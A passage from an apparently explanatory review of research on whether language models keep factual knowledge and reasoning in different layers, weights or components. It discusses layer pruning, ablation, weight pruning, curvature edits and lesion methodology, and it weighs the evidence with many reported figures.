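The results differ between the rows. If long answers were the problem, performance would have dropped on both tests in the right-hand column and held up on both in the left-hand column. From what they call initial evidence, Gromov and colleagues infer that "the shallow layers likely play a critical role in the storing of knowledge" and that deep layers matter for "higher-level computations such as mathematical reasoning".

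The comparison has two weaknesses. When the intact model wrote out its steps, its MMLU score fell from about 69 to about 43 percent. That is only 18 points above chance, compared with 44 without the steps, so deleting layers had less room to lower it. HellaSwag scores may also decline for a reason unrelated to reasoning. A model answers HellaSwag by comparing the probabilities of whole sentences, and the next-token loss shows that each deletion makes those probabilities worse. In MMLU's usual format, the model only has to rank four letters. Song and colleagues later tested the same view with both kinds of scoring.

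The BoolQ results also fit this division of labour poorly. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions that the model has to answer by inference from a passage in the prompt, so it depends more on reading and inference than on stored facts. As more layers were pruned, BoolQ scores after healing stayed flat for about as long as MMLU scores did. MMLU also requires some problem solving, and that ability must have survived the pruning too.

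The published paper's abstract allows another explanation, which is that current training methods may not make good use of the deeper layers. Knowledge would then sit in the earlier layers simply because the deeper ones do little of anything. The immediate fall in GSM8K scores is evidence that the deeper layers do contribute, though parts of them may do little. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) found that some attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention sublayer, put much of their attention on the marker at the start of the text, which carries little information. These heads are concentrated in the deeper layers, and removing them left performance close to normal.

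### What healing repairs

If healing on 328 million tokens of web text could restore facts lost in pruning, a good score afterwards would not show that the deleted layers had been unnecessary for storing those facts.

Gromov and colleagues found that after healing (fine-tuning the model once layers are removed), deleting the deepest layers except the last worked almost as well as deleting a carefully chosen block. They argue from this that healing only repairs the join between the layers on either side of the cut.

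The small amount of training supports them. Llama-2 models were originally trained on about 2 trillion tokens, so healing the 70B model used about one six-thousandth as much text. QLoRA also had little capacity to store new facts. For Llama-2-7B, the rank was 2. Each feed-forward matrix connects vectors of 4,096 and 11,008 numbers, so its correction has 2 × (4,096 + 11,008) = 30,208 weights. With three such matrices in each of 32 layers, the corrections have 2.9 million trainable weights before any deletions, in a model of about 7 billion.

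Gromov and colleagues also varied the rank used in healing, and lower ranks generally gave higher MMLU scores. If healing worked by relearning facts, a higher rank, which adds trainable weights, should have helped. However, for several models, including Llama-2-70B, they chose the rank based on MMLU scores and then used it for the other tests. In Mistral-7B, lowering the rank improved MMLU but worsened next-token loss. Some of the contrast between MMLU and the other tests could therefore come from choosing the rank that suited MMLU best.

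Performance on reasoning tests recovers less easily. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers from several newer models and retrained them on answers the intact models had written. The Llama model regained nearly 90 percent of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63 percent on tests that require written answers.

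They then gave the pruned models more favourable conditions by training all the remaining weights and using only solutions to GSM8K training problems, again written by the intact models.

| GSM8K score in percent | Intact | Pruned | Pruned and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3 | 0.9 | 51.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.4 | 2.1 | 65.2 |

Mistral-7B recovered to only 11.3 percent, compared with 46.1 percent when intact. Shrestha and colleagues also examined Minitron, a public model made by removing half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and training the rest on about 94 billion tokens. Even after additional training, it kept only about half of the original GSM8K performance. They treat this result as suggestive because Minitron's makers pruned and trained it differently.

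If pruning had damaged arithmetic only through a bad join, this kind of training should have repaired most of the damage. The remaining gap suggests that the deleted layers did work that the others could not easily take over. Shrestha and colleagues do not claim that full recovery is impossible, and a longer search for the right training might narrow the gap. The training may have produced its large gains either by repairing the join or by teaching the remaining layers to do arithmetic in a new way.

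### Layers 21 to 29 of Llama-2-7B

Men, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ShortGPT*, arrived at a similar method independently. Their first preprint appeared in 2024 as Gromov and colleagues were finishing theirs. They score each layer separately by its Block Influence:

BI(i) = 1 − average cosine similarity of x(i) and x(i+1)

The average is taken over all tokens in a set of texts. A layer that barely changes the vectors' direction scores close to 0, and Men and colleagues delete the layers with the lowest scores. These layers need not be adjacent, but in Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, the nine lowest-scoring layers were 21 to 29, counting from 0. They found the same nine layers whether the texts were books or MMLU questions.

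Despite that agreement, the nine layers may still be needed for some purposes. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy in Large Language Models* compares two objectives for choosing layers across three model families and finds that they lead to qualitatively different choices. There may be no single ranking of layers that holds for all tasks.

Men and colleagues deleted the nine layers and tested the model without any healing.

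| Score in percent | Intact | Layers 21–29 deleted |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 45.4 | 44.0 |
| BoolQ | 71.6 | 74.7 |
| CommonSenseQA | 64.6 | 48.0 |
| HellaSwag | 71.3 | 53.0 |
| GSM8K | 15.7 | 1.6 |

MMLU and HellaSwag both offer four options, so the drops in their scores are easy to compare. The model lost about 7 percent of its advantage over guessing on MMLU and 39 percent on HellaSwag, which is the pattern Gromov and colleagues describe. CommonSenseQA does not fit the pattern, because Men and colleagues class it as a knowledge test and its score fell by almost 17 points.

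They also explain the GSM8K result differently, arguing that a pruned model makes small errors that accumulate as it writes. To avoid this, they let the prompt skip the nine layers but sent every token the model wrote through all 32. The GSM8K score then fell only from 15.7 to 14.7 percent, so the model evidently did not need these layers to read the problem. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because the model works out the solution while writing, and restoring the layers at that stage would help whether they prevent accumulated errors or carry out the arithmetic.

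In *From Parameters to Performance*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deleted the same nine layers and measured performance on more tasks that they class as reasoning. Scores dropped clearly on HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and WinoGrande (identifying which of two things a sentence refers to). The MMLU score barely changed, and the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, improved slightly. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern after deleting layers 21 to 25 of Qwen-2-7B and layers 58 to 73 of the 80-layer Llama-2-70B.

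These results extend the pattern to more tests and another model family, although the Llama-2-7B experiment largely repeats that of Men and colleagues. The test labels are also debatable. Wang and colleagues group the three tests with declining scores because models that do well on one tend to do well on the others. They attribute this to a shared need for reasoning, but school science questions also require facts.

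Their treatment of GSM8K raises a larger problem for the view. They left it out of the pruning experiment because it requires exact numbers instead of a choice between options. In a separate analysis, they trained a statistical model to predict the scores of about 6,000 open models from their designs. The number of layers was the most useful design feature for predicting scores on ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. For GSM8K, as for MMLU and TruthfulQA, the width of the feed-forward sublayers was more useful.

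Wang and colleagues suggest that models solve many GSM8K problems from memory and do basic arithmetic in their feed-forward sublayers. That would place GSM8K closer to the knowledge tests, whereas Gromov and colleagues use it as a main example of reasoning. However, the analysis is only correlational, and the total number of layers does not show which layers do what.

### Teaching a model false arithmetic

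In *Exploring the Hidden Reasoning Process of Large Language Models by Misleading Them*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the role of depth without ablation. They trained models on arithmetic with altered rules, under which, for example, 4 + 6 = 12, using only bare calculations. They then gave the models word problems, such as one about a farmer who has 4 cows and buys 6 more, and checked whether the models applied the new rules.

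Several models with 3 to 8 billion weights did so after about 3,000 training examples. In one version, which changed the meaning of the digits, accuracy on word problems was generally above 80 percent. Chen and colleagues made the models answer without writing out a calculation, so a model couldn't write the story out as a familiar sum and solve that. They infer that a model first extracts the calculation from the story and then applies the same internal rule it uses for bare sums.

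To find out where this happens, the researchers repeated the training on Phi-3-4B, which has 32 layers, while freezing either its first or its last layers. A frozen layer still processes input, but its weights do not change during training. Freezing early layers lowered performance on both bare calculations and word problems, and the two scores never differed by more than 15 percent. Freezing deep layers did not noticeably lower performance on bare calculations, but performance on word problems fell steeply, and the gap between the two scores eventually reached 80 percent.

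The early layers could thus learn the new answers to bare calculations, but this did not carry over to stories. This makes sense if the model processes the two separately at first and only uses the same layers for both deeper in. Changing how the early layers handle bare calculations would then leave stories unaffected, whereas a change in the shared layers would affect both.

The experiment keeps every layer in place, so it avoids the problem of a broken join. It shows where a model can learn a rule that transfers, which may not be where the original rule of addition is stored. It also covers only one small model and does not test factual knowledge, so it supports only the claim that deep layers reason.

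### A middle stage

More recent work suggests that dividing the layers into early and deep is too coarse. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) divide the layers of Qwen3-8B into outer layers, near the input and the output, and middle layers. They conclude that the outer layers mainly preserve information and pass it on, while the middle layers combine it into something new.

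For their first measure, Zhang and colleagues score pairs of attention heads as the model solves GSM8K problems. A pair gets a high composition score if it keeps, from one generated token to the next, joint information that neither head carries alone. For example, if one head signals how one coin landed and the other signals how a second coin landed, only the two signals together show whether the coins match. A pair gets a high preservation score if it keeps information that each head already carries separately. The heads whose composition score exceeded their preservation score by the most were concentrated in the middle layers.

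This measure is coarse because it reduces each head's output to its size and uses only ten problems. Zhang and colleagues also tested the content of the vectors. The sequences "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" share the pattern ABBA but no words. For each layer, they trained a simple classifier on one vocabulary to recognise six such patterns from what the layer adds to the residual stream, then tested it on the other vocabulary. The classifiers did best in the middle layers, where the identity of the visible word was also harder to recover.

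They then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the contributions of later layers changed:

D(s, ℓ) = ‖normal contribution of ℓ − its contribution without s‖ / ‖normal contribution of ℓ‖

Here s is the skipped layer and ℓ is a later one. Skipping middle layers tended to cause the largest changes. Zhang and colleagues removed individual heads from Gemma3-12B and measured GSM8K accuracy directly. Accuracy fell fastest when they first removed the heads that most strongly combined information, more slowly when they removed heads at random, and slowest when they first removed the heads that preserved information.

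The position of the middle stage varies between models. It began earlier in Qwen3-4B and was less sharply defined in Gemma3-12B. In Llama-3.1-8B, heads of the two types alternated across the intermediate layers. Zhang and colleagues did not test fact recall. When they describe outer layers as preserving information, they mean information from the prompt, not stored facts about the world.

Given their results, a drop in accuracy after deleting deep layers may not show that those layers reason. Layers 21 to 29 of Llama-2-7B begin about two-thirds of the way through the model. If the last layers mainly turn a finished result into a prediction of the next word, deleting them could ruin a GSM8K answer even when the middle layers have done the reasoning correctly.

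Shrestha and colleagues tested arithmetic more directly. They removed single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and gave it 200 short calculations such as (7 + 5) − 6. They scored only the first token of each answer, so errors could not accumulate over a long solution. Accuracy dropped most when they removed a layer near the middle. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the layers whose removal led to frequent arithmetic mistakes were deeper.

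## The view that a few layers carry reasoning while facts are spread out

Gromov and colleagues removed blocks of many layers at once. Nepal and colleagues switched off one layer at a time and found that mathematics depended heavily on one or two layers, while fact recall depended a little on all of them. Their main aim was to learn whether post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text, changes which layers matter for mathematics, rather than to locate facts.

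### Critical layers for mathematics

The experiments used four versions each of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 28. The base versions were trained only to predict text. The instruction-tuned versions were also trained to follow instructions, the distilled versions were trained on answers written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, and the remaining versions were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct solutions. Each version attempted 1,000 GSM8K problems and MATH500, a set of 500 problems in seven branches of mathematics, and answered 1,000 TriviaQA questions without documents to consult.

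In Qwen, the critical layer was 23 (counting from 0), and its neighbours mattered less. In Llama, the critical layers were 15 and 18. Without a critical layer, accuracy in mathematics fell by 60 to 80 percent. The same layers stood out at all five difficulty levels of MATH500. On TriviaQA, the largest drops were only 10 to 30 percent, and no layer stood out. Without certain very early layers, both models also stopped writing coherent text, which Nepal and colleagues treat as a separate kind of failure.

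The critical layers differ in which sublayers matter. In Qwen's layer 23 and Llama's layer 15, removing either the attention or the feed-forward sublayer caused some of the damage that removing the whole layer did. In Llama's layer 18, removing the feed-forward sublayer alone caused about as much damage as removing the whole layer, while removing attention had little effect.

Shrestha and colleagues, from the same research group, found similar sharp drops on GSM8K and a programming test, at layers that varied with the model and the task. Removing layers affected news summarization much less. Qwen and Llama still produced largely fluent text near the sharp drops, so the models had not broken down entirely. However, removing layer 23 from Qwen also caused many errors in matching parentheses in code. That layer therefore serves more than mathematics, and it may support basic operations such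 as arithmetic rather than reasoning itself.

Some of the contrast with TriviaQA could come from the tests themselves, because errors compound on problems with several steps. If removing a layer lowered the chance of getting each step right from 98 to 80 percent, accuracy would fall by 18 percent on one-step questions but by 70 percent on six-step problems. But if removing a layer did such general damage, that layer should also stand out on TriviaQA, though less sharply, and Nepal and colleagues report only small fluctuations there.

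### Facts without an address

If early layers held the knowledge and deep layers did the reasoning, removing early layers should harm fact recall most, and removing deep layers should harm mathematics most. In these experiments, facts were not concentrated at any particular depth. The critical layer for mathematics was about five-sixths of the way through Qwen, but the two critical layers in Llama were near the middle. Shrestha and colleagues could remove some of Llama's deeper layers with minimal effect.

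Gromov and colleagues' MMLU results are hard to reconcile with this view. If facts are spread evenly over all layers, deleting 40 percent of the layers should destroy many of them, yet Llama-2 models kept most of their MMLU scores. One possible explanation is that MMLU is multiple-choice, and a damaged model may still select a correct answer that it can no longer produce without the options.

Each fact might involve many layers, or each might sit in a single layer, with different facts in different layers. In the second case, removing one of 28 layers would lose about 4 percent of the facts without affecting the rest. Average accuracy on 1,000 questions can't distinguish these cases, but one could tell them apart by checking whether the model fails on the same questions when different layers are removed.

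*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) offers some independent support. It identifies 15 layers that specialise in recall, most of them between layers 3 and 19, and only three in reasoning (1, 2 and 18). Disabling the recall components lowered fact recall by 15 percent and reasoning by 2 or 3 percent. Disabling the reasoning components lowered performance on linguistic puzzles by 14 percent and recall by 3 percent. General damage is an unlikely explanation, because each set of components mainly affected its own task. But a 14 percent drop is far from a collapse, and two of the three reasoning layers are near the input, where Nepal and colleagues found that ablation left models unable to write.

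The choice of method also affects which layers appear important. In *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (2026), layers 0, 1, 2, 7, 14 and 31 of Llama-3.1-8B rank among the most important under ablation. When layers are ranked by the changes fine-tuning makes to them, the top layers are 24 to 31. Neither list includes layer 15 or 18, but ranking layers by importance is different from searching for layers whose removal sharply lowers mathematics performance.

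### The effect of post-training

The critical layers were the same in all four forms of each model. Nepal and colleagues conclude that these layers become critical during initial training and that later training refines them without shifting their role to other layers. The eight models provide only about two independent cases, because the forms within each family are closely related.

Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, reached a different conclusion about the distilled Llama model. They estimated how much each weight matrix contributes to behaviours such as backtracking, in which a model abandons one line of thought for another. The feed-forward up matrix in the final layer was the most important, which they attribute to distillation. Reducing only this matrix to 3 bits per weight lowered average accuracy on three reasoning tests from 65.2 to 48.9 percent.

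However, doing the same to the up matrix in the first layer, which they had rated the least important of the up matrices, lowered accuracy to 50.5 percent. Their estimates therefore do not always predict the damage. They also measured the importance of single matrices rather than whole layers, so both teams could be right.

### How the grouping of tokens changes

To explore what the critical layers might do, Nepal and colleagues examined how each layer groups the tokens in a prompt. They gave the models one long text containing 14 mathematics problems with solutions and recorded every token's vector after every layer. At each layer, they sorted the vectors into 50 clusters of similar vectors, then compared these clusters with those at layer 0. Their measure was normalized mutual information:

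NMI(C, D) = I(C, D) / ((H(C) + H(D)) / 2)

Here C and D are two ways of grouping the same tokens. H(C) is the uncertainty about which group in C a token belongs to, and I(C, D) is how much knowing its group in D reduces that uncertainty. For example, an earlier layer might group the tokens 3, 7, + and × into numbers and operators. If a later layer keeps those groups, the NMI is 1. If it groups 3 with + and 7 with × instead, the NMI is 0, because knowing a token's earlier group doesn't help predict its later one.

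On the mathematics text, the NMI dropped sharply between layers 20 and 25 in Qwen and between layers 13 and 18 in Llama, ranges that include the critical layers. Nepal and colleagues conjecture that the models combine different types of tokens there, such as numbers and operators, and that solving a problem requires learning how these relate. The NMI hardly changed on a similar text of 20 trivia questions with answers.

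Nepal and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. It relies on one prompt per task, and joining unrelated problems may have affected the results. The models also only processed finished solutions rather than generating their own. The researchers suggest that the trivia text may have produced a flat line because it contains fewer types of tokens. If so, the difference could reflect the texts rather than how the models recall facts. Even for mathematics, the analysis shows only that the regrouping and the critical layers occur at similar depths.

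### Facts fail first when single weights go

When Jin and colleagues pruned individual weights, fact recall failed before the ability to process information in the prompt, which looks like the opposite pattern. The table shows how many weights they could remove before average accuracy across four models fell by more than 5 percent of its original value.

| Task | Help in the prompt | Weights removable |
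|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | None | 30% |
| WebQuestions | None | 40% |
| TriviaQA | Text containing the answer | 50% |
| NaturalQuestions | Text containing the answer | 60% |
| DisentQA | Text containing a made-up answer | 70% |
| Learning a linear rule | 32 labelled examples | 60% |
| Learning a small neural network's rule | 32 labelled examples | 60% |
| Learning a decision tree | 32 labelled examples | 70% |

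DisentQA separates reasoning from factual recall most clearly. The prompt includes text with a made-up answer that contradicts the true one, and the model has to give the made-up answer, so it can't succeed by recalling the fact. In the other tests with supporting text, a model could still answer from memory.

The tasks stayed in the same order when Jin and colleagues used a different pruning method or different models, although the thresholds changed. With Wanda, a simpler pruning method, they could remove 30 percent of the weights for TriviaQA without documents, 40 percent for TriviaQA with documents, and 50 percent for the linear rule. For two models from the Pythia family, the figures were 20, 30 and 50 percent.

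They also compared OPT models of different sizes, all trained on the same amount of text. Going from 30 billion to 13 billion weights reduced fact recall by more than 5 percent, while even the model with 6.7 billion weights stayed within 5 percent of the 30-billion model at answering questions from supporting text. Fact recall therefore seems to depend more on a model's size than answering from supporting text does, whether the model has been pruned or was trained at a smaller size.

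### A possible reconciliation

Both results could be true if, as Jin and colleagues suggest, storing facts takes many weights and processing takes few. Selective pruning might then keep the few weights that processing needs while gradually removing facts. Removing a whole layer deletes all of its weights, so the model loses any essential step that happens there but only a small part of its stored facts.

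Suppose a model has 32 equal layers and one step in solving problems uses 1 percent of the weights in layer 15. A method that removes 60 percent of all weights could leave that 1 percent intact. Switching off layer 15 removes only about 3 percent of the model's weights but destroys the step.

This reconciliation is an inference that neither team tested. Their tasks differed greatly, since Jin and colleagues' models copied an answer or chose a label, while Nepal and colleagues' models wrote out long calculations. The results also fit poorly with the idea that fact recall declines in proportion to the weights removed. Removing one layer, about 3 percent of the weights, reduced fact recall by up to 10 to 30 percent, whereas selectively pruning 30 percent of the weights reduced it by only 5 percent. Removing a layer may also disrupt the layers after it, or many of the pruned weights may have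 stored little to begin with.

*UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) supports part of this view. It compares two smaller versions of Llama-3.1-8B that are similar in size and were retrained in the same way. One, Minitron, has half the layers of the original, while the other keeps all the layers but makes them narrower. The version with fewer layers scored slightly higher on MMLU, 60.9 against 58.0 percent, but much lower on GSM8K, 30.0 against 51.6. Removing layers thus reduced performance on arithmetic problems much more than narrowing them did, while the choice between the two made little difference to knowledge.

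Their pruning results are less favourable. They used Wanda to remove half the weights of the instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models.

| Score in percent | Llama-3.1-8B, intact | Llama-3.1-8B, pruned | Qwen-2.5-7B, intact | Qwen-2.5-7B, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 61.4 | 40.6 | 71.8 | 67.0 |
| GSM8K | 76.8 | 19.5 | 86.7 | 75.8 |

Von Rad and colleagues conclude that compression preserves knowledge better than reasoning. If selective pruning spared the weights that processing needs, Llama's GSM8K score should have held up better. But guessing scores 25 percent on MMLU and almost nothing on GSM8K, which explains part of the gap between the two benchmarks. Counting only performance above those levels, Llama lost 57 percent on MMLU and 75 percent on GSM8K, while Qwen lost 10 and 13 percent. Unlike Jin and colleagues' tests, MMLU also does not require a model to produce a fact unaided.

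These pruning methods estimate which weights are important by running the model on sample texts, usually ordinary web pages, which contain little mathematics. When von Rad and colleagues used mathematics and science problems instead, the GSM8K score of a pruned Llama model rose from 36.9 to 55 percent. Weights that appear unimportant on the sample texts may therefore be important for tasks those texts don't cover.

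Zhang, Kwek and colleagues tested one model, a distilled Llama with 70 billion weights, on facts and several kinds of reasoning. Their tests included AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and a temporal test that asks when an event could have happened, given a person's schedule. They also used MuSiQue, which requires a model to combine several facts, without giving the model any documents.

| Weights removed | MuSiQue, exact answers | AIME | Temporal reasoning |
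|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.0% | 63.3% | 100.0% |
| 30% | 14.0% | 63.3% | 99.6% |
| 40% | 6.0% | 56.7% | 98.8% |
| 50% | 6.0% | 26.7% | 97.2% |
| 60% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95.6% |

Factual recall failed first, as in Jin and colleagues' experiments, but difficult mathematics failed soon after. Simple reasoning about information in the prompt lasted much longer. The reconciliation may therefore hold for simple processing but not for every task that researchers call reasoning. The exact order of the first two failures is uncertain because the figures come from single runs and MuSiQue started from a low score.

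*Less is MoE* (2026) reports more direct evidence that mathematics relies on few weights. It studied a model that sends each token through only some of its feed-forward blocks. Switching off about 12 of the model's 1.35 million feed-forward neurons lowered its score on GSM8K, a math benchmark, from 35.9 to 0.8 percent. But the altered model often repeated the question or wrote nothing, so the neurons may support writing in general rather than mathematics specifically.

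*The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports a similar collapse, from 60.4 to 2.6 percent, after removing a single attention head. In a second model, removing one of three randomly chosen early heads also lowered the score by 45 points. The paper draws no conclusion from the experiment, because a large drop is weak evidence of a component's role if removing unrelated components can cause one too.

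### Directions within a layer

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), at the interpretability company Goodfire, looked for a division within layers instead of between them. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, they split weight matrices into components and sorted these by how much the model's predictions depend on each one across many texts.

The measure is curvature, which is how sharply the model's error rises as its weights move away from their trained values. Suppose component A has a curvature of 1 on each of 1,000 texts, while component B has a curvature of 100 on one of those texts and 0 on the rest. B matters more than A for that one text, but its average curvature is 0.1, compared with 1 for A. A low average can therefore indicate a component that matters only in a few special cases, such as memorised passages.

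To find the components, they rewrote each matrix W as a sum:

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, with curvature of component ij ≈ λᵢμⱼ

Each vⱼ is a direction in the matrix's input vectors, and μⱼ measures how strongly typical inputs point along it. Each uᵢ is a direction in the output, and λᵢ measures how sensitive the error is to changes along it. A component has high curvature if typical texts produce inputs that point strongly along its input direction and changes along its output direction affect the predictions.

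Merullo and colleagues edited the gate and up matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25 of the 32-layer OLMo-2 7B. They kept the highest-curvature components, up to 60 percent of the total curvature, and removed the rest.

| Type of task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with supporting text | 93–99% |
| Questions without supporting text | 74–86% |
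| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

After the edit, TriviaQA accuracy fell from 78.0 to 64.8 percent without documents, but only from 76.0 to 72.0 percent with them. Accuracy on a test of logical expressions built from "true" and "false" rose from 76.4 to 81.2 percent. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain the drop on TriviaQA, because another method for suppressing recitation hurt the model's prediction of ordinary text slightly more than this edit did, yet TriviaQA accuracy stayed at 76.6 percent.

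The edit affected mathematics more like fact recall than like logic, lowering the GSM8K score from 67.5 to 44.7 percent. In one problem about sheep in three cities, the edited model wrote the same solution as the original until the final sum, where it gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised some arithmetic, or that precise calculation may need specialised components that few other tasks use, but their results do not show which explanation is right.

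Accuracy fell most on rare facts. The model could still name the largest city of most countries, but its accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78 percent. This fits the idea that low-curvature components handle special cases, although the ranking of facts by frequency was approximate and came from an earlier OLMo model.

Merullo and colleagues chose layers 23 to 25 after searching for the edit that best suppressed recitation without too much other damage, so the experiment does not show that facts or arithmetic are located mainly there. Within these layers, however, they could remove components that facts and arithmetic need while leaving those that logical reasoning needs. Deleting whole layers would remove both kinds of component, and the resulting scores could not separate their contributions.

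## The view that damage does not show where anything is stored

The three views described so far all treat damage as evidence of where something is stored. Several independent lines of research give reasons to doubt this inference. Some concern what damage can prove about any complicated system, and others concern how language models react when a part is missing.

### What a lesion can prove

A lesion is damage to one part of a system, such as an injury to one region of the brain. If a patient loses an ability after a lesion, the damaged region was necessary for that ability, at least in that patient and after that injury. The loss does not show that the region contained the knowledge behind the ability.

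Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the method on a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and an early Atari games console, running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They disabled the processor's 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 stopped some games but not others.

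Each of these 385 transistors helps with a simple operation, such as addition, that matters for one game and not for another, so it would be misleading to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors". The processor reads a game's instructions from memory, so even the transistors that Donkey Kong could not start without stored no part of the game.

Neuroscientists get stronger evidence by comparing how damage affects different abilities. In a single dissociation, damage to part A harms task 1 and spares task 2. A double dissociation adds a second part, B, where damage harms task 2 and spares task 1.

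A single dissociation, in which damage stops one task but spares another, may show only that the first task is more demanding. Suppose mathematics fails when a model's general quality drops below 80, and fact recall fails when it drops below 50. Any damage that lowers quality to 70 will then stop mathematics and spare recall, wherever in the model it occurs. General damage could not stop recall and spare mathematics, so this explanation would fail if removing some layer had that effect.

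Nepal and colleagues found only half of a double dissociation, since they report no layer whose removal harmed recall but spared mathematics. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* comes closer to a full one, because each of its two sets of components mainly affected its own task.

Even a double dissociation does not locate stored content. If removing one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and removing another stops only Space Invaders, the two games show a perfect double dissociation, yet neither transistor stores a game. The result shows that the two tasks depend on different parts, but not what those parts do.

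Jonas and Kording partly blame their choice of tasks. A video game uses many of the processor's functions at once. They suggest they might have learned more from the lesions if they could have made the processor repeat a single mathematical operation. By the same reasoning, GSM8K is a poor test for locating arithmetic, since it also requires reading a story and planning several steps. The short calculations that Shrestha and colleagues used come closer to isolating one function.

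### Lost facts and lost access

A damaged model may fail to answer a question because it no longer contains the fact, or because it still contains the fact but can't retrieve it. Suppose a model answers 80 percent of a set of questions correctly before it is damaged and 40 percent afterwards. The score would be the same whether the damage erased half of the facts the model had been using or erased none and stopped the model from retrieving half of them.

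Hoang, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Do Compressed LLMs Forget Knowledge?*, tried to tell whether compression had erased facts or only "displaced" them by looking at what it takes to repair a compressed model. They reasoned that a model that had lost the facts would need new weights to relearn them, while a change to the input might be enough to redirect a model that still had them.

They compressed Llama-7B and OPT-6.7B either by storing each weight in 3 bits or by removing half of the weights. They then tried two kinds of repair, with the same amount of training text for each. One was LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices, as QLoRA does. The other left the weights unchanged and trained a prompt, a series of up to 150 vectors placed before the input. In the most elaborate version, they trained two prompts, and the model used whichever one received more attention from the input.

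The table gives the best Llama-7B result for each kind of repair.

| Score in percent | Compressed | With trained prompts | With LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-bit weights, average of nine tests | 57.6 | 58.8 | 58.1 |
| 3-bit weights, TriviaQA | 33.0 | 36.4 | 34.9 |
| Half the weights removed, average of nine tests | 57.2 | 57.5 | 57.6 |
| Half the weights removed, TriviaQA | 28.9 | 30.9 | 33.3 |

After quantization, the prompts recovered more than LoRA did, although they had less than a fifth as many trainable parameters as the smallest LoRA version. Hoang and colleagues conclude that compression mostly displaces knowledge. The TriviaQA gain of 3.4 points is good evidence that the compressed model still stored some facts it could not retrieve. The prompts are unlikely to have supplied the answers, because they had only about 600,000 parameters and were trained on general text rather than trivia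 questions.

The pruning results fit Hoang and colleagues' conclusion less well. In the pruned models, LoRA raised the TriviaQA score by 4.4 points, while trained prompts raised it by only 2. By their criterion, removing weights seems to have erased more than rounding them did. But the criterion is loose, since LoRA can redirect a model as well as teach it, and a trained prompt may improve the form of the model's answers.

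A fact that returns without new weights was probably still stored in the model, but failing to recover a fact doesn't show that it is gone, because a better prompt might recover it. Hoang and colleagues also compressed weights throughout the model rather than removing whole layers. Their result makes lost access a plausible effect of damage, but it doesn't show how much of the harm from removing a layer comes from lost access. Healing a pruned model doesn't show this either.

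### What replaces the missing output

No replacement for a component's output is neutral, and zero can be especially disruptive. According to *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), zeroing a component that is irrelevant to a task can still disturb later components that matter for it, because they all read the same residual stream. Replacing the output with its average disturbs them less. The experiments supported this, since a working submodel had to keep more components with zero ablation than with mean ablation.

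Li and Janson call the harm from inserting misleading information "spoofing", and it can happen in two ways. The replacement may resemble the output for a different prompt, so that later layers work correctly but on the wrong prompt. Or it may be inconsistent with the rest of the residual stream, producing a combination that never occurred in training. This happened in the toy model, where the third layer received unfamiliar numbers after the second was removed.

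The effect of an ablation can depend heavily on the value that replaces a component's output. In a small example, a component outputs 2 on 70 percent of prompts and 10 on the other 30 percent. The next layer gives the right answer if it receives the correct number for the prompt, a wrong answer if it receives the other number, and nonsense if it receives anything else.

| Replacement | What the next layer receives | Right answers |
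|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | The correct number | 100% |
| Zero | 0 | 0% |
| Average output | 4.4 | 0% |
| Output on a random prompt | 2 or 10 | 58% |
| Best constant | 2 | 70% |

All four replacements remove the same information, namely which kind of prompt the model received. Without it, the next layer can at best be right 70 percent of the time. The true cost of the missing information is therefore 30 points, and any further loss comes from spoofing. (The 58 percent is the chance that the random prompt is of the same kind as the real one, 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3.)

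To find the constant for optimal ablation, Li and Janson start from the average output and adjust it by gradient descent until the ablated model's predictions are as close as possible to the intact model's. They prove that no other prompt-independent replacement does less harm, because the harm from a random replacement is the average of the harm from each of its possible values, and that average can't be lower than the harm from the least harmful value.

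They measured the difference in GPT-2 small on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the model should continue with "John". They ablated attention heads and feed-forward sublayers one at a time. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33.0 percent as much harm as substituting the component's average output, 17.7 percent as much as substituting its output on a random prompt, and 11.1 percent as much as replacing its output with zeros. On that task, about nine-tenths of the harm from zeroing a typical component therefore came from the zeros rather than the missing information.

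The choice of replacement output also changed which components looked important. For a reference ranking, Li and Janson replaced each component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names, which removes the relevant information and disturbs little else. The correlation with this ranking was 0.91 for optimal ablation, 0.83 for average outputs and 0.59 for zero.

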